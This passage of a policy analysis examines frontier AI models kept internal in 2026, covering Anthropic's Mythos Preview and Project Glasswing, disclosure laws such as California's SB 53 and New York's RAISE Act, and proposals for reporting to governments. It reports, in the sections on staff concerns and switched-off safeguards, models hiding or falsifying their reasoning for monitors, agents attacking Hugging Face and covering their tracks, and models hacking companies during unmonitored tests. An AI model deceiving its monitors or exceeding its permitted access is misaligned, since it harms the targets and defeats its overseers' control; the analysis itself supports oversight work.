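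Anthropic was least certain of its judgement about automated research. The model's capabilities had risen faster than the earlier trend, but Anthropic attributed this to causes other than AI speeding up its research. It concluded that Mythos Preview couldn't compress two years of AI progress into one, the threshold in its policy, but was less confident of this than for any earlier model. Mythos Preview had reached the top of many of the objectively scored tests, so Anthropic relied more on noisy trends and staff opinions.

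For flaws that were still unfixed, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the full description. Nobody can work out the flaw from the string. When Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can recompute the string and confirm that the text existed in April. An evaluator could do the same with redacted evidence. If METR published a hash of its unredacted assessment of Anthropic now and the full text in a year, readers could check that the text had not changed.

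### What defenders gained

By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated cyberattacks from start to finish.

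Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. It published enough figures to show where the work slowed down:

| Stage reached by May 22 | High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source software |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Assessed, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as high or critical severity | 1,094 |
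| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

(Some maintainers asked for reports without the usual assessment, so not every reported flaw went through the stages in order.)

Maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. They had patched a smaller share of flaws of all severities, 97 of 1,596, according to the dashboard that Coopersmith (2026) quoted to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. This is partly because many reports were recent and the industry normally allows 90 days. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't write patches fast enough.

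Over three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code. Anthropic thinks they were faster than volunteer projects largely because they didn't have to wait for volunteers to write the patches. A stronger model finds more flaws, but it does little to shorten that wait, at least until maintainers trust it to write the patches too. Glasswing therefore helped organisations with their own security teams more than it helped volunteer projects.

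The head start was also short. On June 2, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. It expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that, as far as Anthropic knew, no developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. Within ten days, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class that passes queries on some dangerous topics to the weaker Opus 4.8. Flaws that Anthropic had reported since April had not yet reached the end of the 90 days. How much this mattered depends on the new model's safeguards. Testers had spent thousands of hours attacking them without finding a general way around them.

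### Why withholding a model need not slow its developer

Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public knew what it could do. In March, the company's researchers estimated a roughly fourfold gain in output from the model, and withholding it from customers did not reduce that gain.

Suppose a new model makes research 30% faster. If a company keeps it internal for six months, the company does work that would have taken 7.8 months at the old pace, while its rivals do six months' worth, so its lead grows by 1.8 months. If the company releases the model, rivals can use it too and the lead grows less. The leader reaches the next level of capability just as soon either way, or possibly sooner if it keeps the model internal, because it doesn't have to use computing power to serve customers.

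Field and colleagues heard this argument about computing power in 10 of their 25 interviews. One former frontier researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might produce research worth $1 million in salaries. Seventeen of the 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems that are good at coding or research for themselves. Twenty gave a clear answer on whether AI companies would release models that can speed up AI research. Half of those expected the companies to keep the models internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or on government.

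Some expected companies to compromise by selling weaker versions of their models and keeping the full ones to themselves, which would bring in revenue while denying rivals the best research tool. The Mythos Preview episode only partly fits this forecast, because a model of the same class was on sale about two months after the announcement.

### Staff who think their models can't be released

In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI said that many employees no longer believe the companies' strongest internal models can be safely released (Mills, 2026, *AI employees sound alarm*). They said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. Some models had reportedly hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.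 Staff disagreed about whether to keep future frontier models internal or stop training them.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and cited its recent delay in pretraining. It also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Anthropic is right that withholding a model is an effective way to stop customers from misusing it, but the sources were mostly worried about models that people can't control. Such a model may be more dangerous inside the company, where it can work on the company's code and help train its successor. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased models.

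The report is hard to weigh because its sources are anonymous and it includes no test results. People who talk to a journalist about safety are also likely to be more worried than their colleagues. But the claim about hidden reasoning fits what Pachocki disclosed about GPT-6 Astra in September, and neither company disputed the account of the internal tests in its reply.

### Safeguards that companies switch off

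Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, gave a related warning on September 29. Chan said companies often run models internally without safeguards and before much safety testing (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Chan and Manning had published a paper on automated AI research the day before, with co-authors including Pachocki of OpenAI and Clark of Anthropic.

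OpenAI said it had deliberately left its safeguards off for the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic said in July that Claude models had hacked three companies during testing while running without the monitoring it uses on public versions.

Testers have good reason to switch off a model's refusals when they need to find out whether it could help build a biological weapon, and Anthropic used a version without refusals to assess Mythos Preview. But this testing doesn't require removing the monitoring, and a model that refuses nothing needs stronger containment. By August, Anthropic reported that its monitors covered all of its agents' actions, which would close part of the gap if the monitors are good at recognising misbehaviour.

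Chan also doubted that the safety tests companies publish reflect how they use their models. Outsiders usually see only tests of the public version with its filters on, which reveal little about an internal copy that has no filters and can access the company's servers.

### What outsiders lose

When a company never releases its best model, outside researchers can study it only by invitation. Anthropic invited government bodies and other testers of its choosing to examine Mythos Preview. In November, even METR had to rely on the company's own scores for unreleased models.

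Public measurements also lag behind internal models. If the best internal model is three months ahead of the best public one, METR's recent trend implies that the internal model can complete tasks that are nearly 80% longer. A legislator who judges the state of AI from public products would be using outdated information and wouldn't know the size of the lag.

Releasing a model also exposes it to far more people than any testing programme does. Within days of Fable 5's release, someone told the American government about a possible way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic thought the finding was minor, but companies can learn from minor findings too. An internal model is scrutinised only by staff, who may have reasons to keep quiet.

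The people Field and colleagues interviewed worried most about concentrated power and progress accelerating out of public view. They were divided over fixed regulatory limits, but almost all favoured measures to increase transparency.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and its voluntary code of practice describes how developers can comply.

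| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | The same | Those that put general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations |
| Published documents | A safety framework, and a report on each new model deployed | The same | Summaries, where they are needed to manage serious risks |
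| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Internal use | The framework must cover it, and the state receives confidential summaries | The framework must cover it, and incident reports must mention it | Little, until the developer puts the model on the market |
| Automated AI research | Not named | Not named | One of the capabilities to consider when assessing risk |
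| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's lawmakers brought the RAISE Act much closer to California's law before the governor signed the final version in March. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks and transparency reports the two laws require as identical. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that differences remain, including the 72-hour deadline and a new state office that can make rules. Large developers must also file a statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Because this duty applies before development, it can cover internal models, but the statement discloses the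 company's identity and ownership rather than the model's capabilities.

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Neither of the other states has this requirement. An audit could reveal more than a company's own report, particularly if auditors can see how the company uses models internally.

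Under California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving a model to 50 companies to secure their software probably counts as deployment, even if the public can't use it. A model that only the developer's staff use is not deployed, so it never triggers a public report.

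Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request. A risk is "catastrophic" if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and involves a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without human oversight or escaping control. Under this definition, a company would not have to report that its research had doubled in speed.

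Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. This lets a company openly withhold commercially valuable information without having to present the reason as a safety concern. METR followed a similar rule in its assessment of Anthropic.

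SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The list doesn't include journalists or evaluators such as METR, so these provisions would not cover most of what staff told Axios, or a dispute like the one over the three researchers OpenAI fired.

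### Would the laws have compelled the disclosures of 2026?

Companies disclosed a great deal in 2026 without waiting for a law to require it. Measured against the text of SB 53, most of it was voluntary:

| Disclosure | What SB 53 would have required |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview | Summaries of the risk assessments, if the model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train |
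| OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack | Possibly a confidential incident report |
| Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, with their code | Nothing |
| The share of research AI does, and what monitors block | Nothing |
| METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's models are improving | Nothing |
| Loss curves, and scores for unreleased models | Nothing |
| The computing power used to train Claude models | Nothing public |

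The condition in the first row matters because Kaplan disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A company that has trained any larger model still counts as a frontier developer, but the public reports, internal-use summaries and incident reports cover only models above the threshold. The protections for employees also cover risks from such a company's smaller models. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to change the definition.

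The system card may also have been late. SB 53 requires the report no later than deployment, but many Glasswing partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before Anthropic published the card. If the law applied to Mythos Preview, the card was on time only if those partners had mainly been evaluating the model.

The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify. Nobody appears to have died, and the damage was probably far below $1 billion. But SB 53 also requires a report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. According to Manning, the agents tried to cover their tracks and alter the record of their reasoning. As far as is known, the test was not meant to provoke deception, so the duty to report depends on how much the attack changed anyone's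 estimate of catastrophic risk. A company could reasonably argue that it didn't have to report.

European law would have required more disclosure, but mainly to regulators. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) contrasts California's public reports with the EU's disclosures to authorities. The EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations covers more models than California's. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028. Developers must also document the computing power used to train the models they sell in Europe, so officials could have learned before December that outsiders were overestimating how much Anthropic had used. Signatories of the code may remove sensitive commercial information from any summary they publish.

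The penalties also differ greatly. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large under SB 53, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Anthropic. A company with $10 billion in revenue could face a European fine of $300 million. A developer that thought a disclosure would shorten its lead by months might prefer to pay the Californian fine, although it would also have to accept the publicity.

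### Telling governments about internal models

A more direct approach is to require companies to tell their own governments what their internal models can do. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, recommended that developers rapidly disclose potentially catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research, including those from agents that only staff use. Governments could interview technical staff and evaluate internal models continuously instead of waiting for a release.

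The recommendation came from a workshop of 20 people, and the paper's co-authors include researchers at American and Chinese institutions. Because each company would report to its own government, no developer would have to open its servers to a rival state. For the same reason, the reports wouldn't help the United States and China verify a joint slowdown.

Clymer and colleagues want the arrangement in place by the time AI agents could quickly reach catastrophic capabilities, for example within a year. "Catastrophic" means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The agents would also have to reach these capabilities with help from only a handful of people and less than 100 times the computing used to train a frontier model. The researchers accept that AI may never cross this very high threshold, but they meant it as a date to prepare for, because most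 of the safety measures would take over two years to put in place.

SB 53's confidential summaries are a modest version of this idea. They go to a state office that isn't responsible for national security, and they summarise the company's own assessment. They may also be too infrequent, since models can improve a great deal in the three months between them.

Neither arrangement would clearly have covered Mythos Preview's skill at hacking. Anthropic attributed the model's gains to causes other than AI-accelerated research, so on a strict reading the recommendation wouldn't have applied. Anthropic talked to American officials about the model anyway. An older proposal, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024), fits the case better. It suggested that companies tell a coordinator in the American government about any capability that could seriously threaten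 public safety, whatever produced it. Before the public found out, the coordinator would alert the agencies best placed to respond.

Glasswing worked roughly this way, except that Anthropic acted as the coordinator and picked the defenders itself. A government might have chosen more hospitals and water companies at the start, since Anthropic didn't add many from those industries until June, but it might also have been slower. O'Brien and colleagues warned that vague definitions could lead companies to send more reports than reviewers could handle, or to leave out important ones.

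American federal policy remains voluntary. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may give the government access to certain powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* quotes a passage ruling out any mandatory licence or approval before release. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes existing agreements with CAISI, a federal testing centre, which also concern models that companies are about to release. A company that planned to keep a model internal could still consult the government, but it would not have an upcoming release as a reason to do so.

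Companies may also fear what a government will do with the information they disclose. On June 12, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. To comply, Anthropic had to switch off both models for every customer. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, which it believed came from a report of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards. The company also said other public models could find the same flaws. The government withdrew the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation.

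The order applied to Anthropic's own staff, which shows that a government can restrict internal use. It also gives developers a reason to volunteer less information. Anthropic said it supports a power to block unsafe deployments, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Companies would have less reason to hide worrying results from officials if they knew what evidence officials needed before acting and how to appeal.
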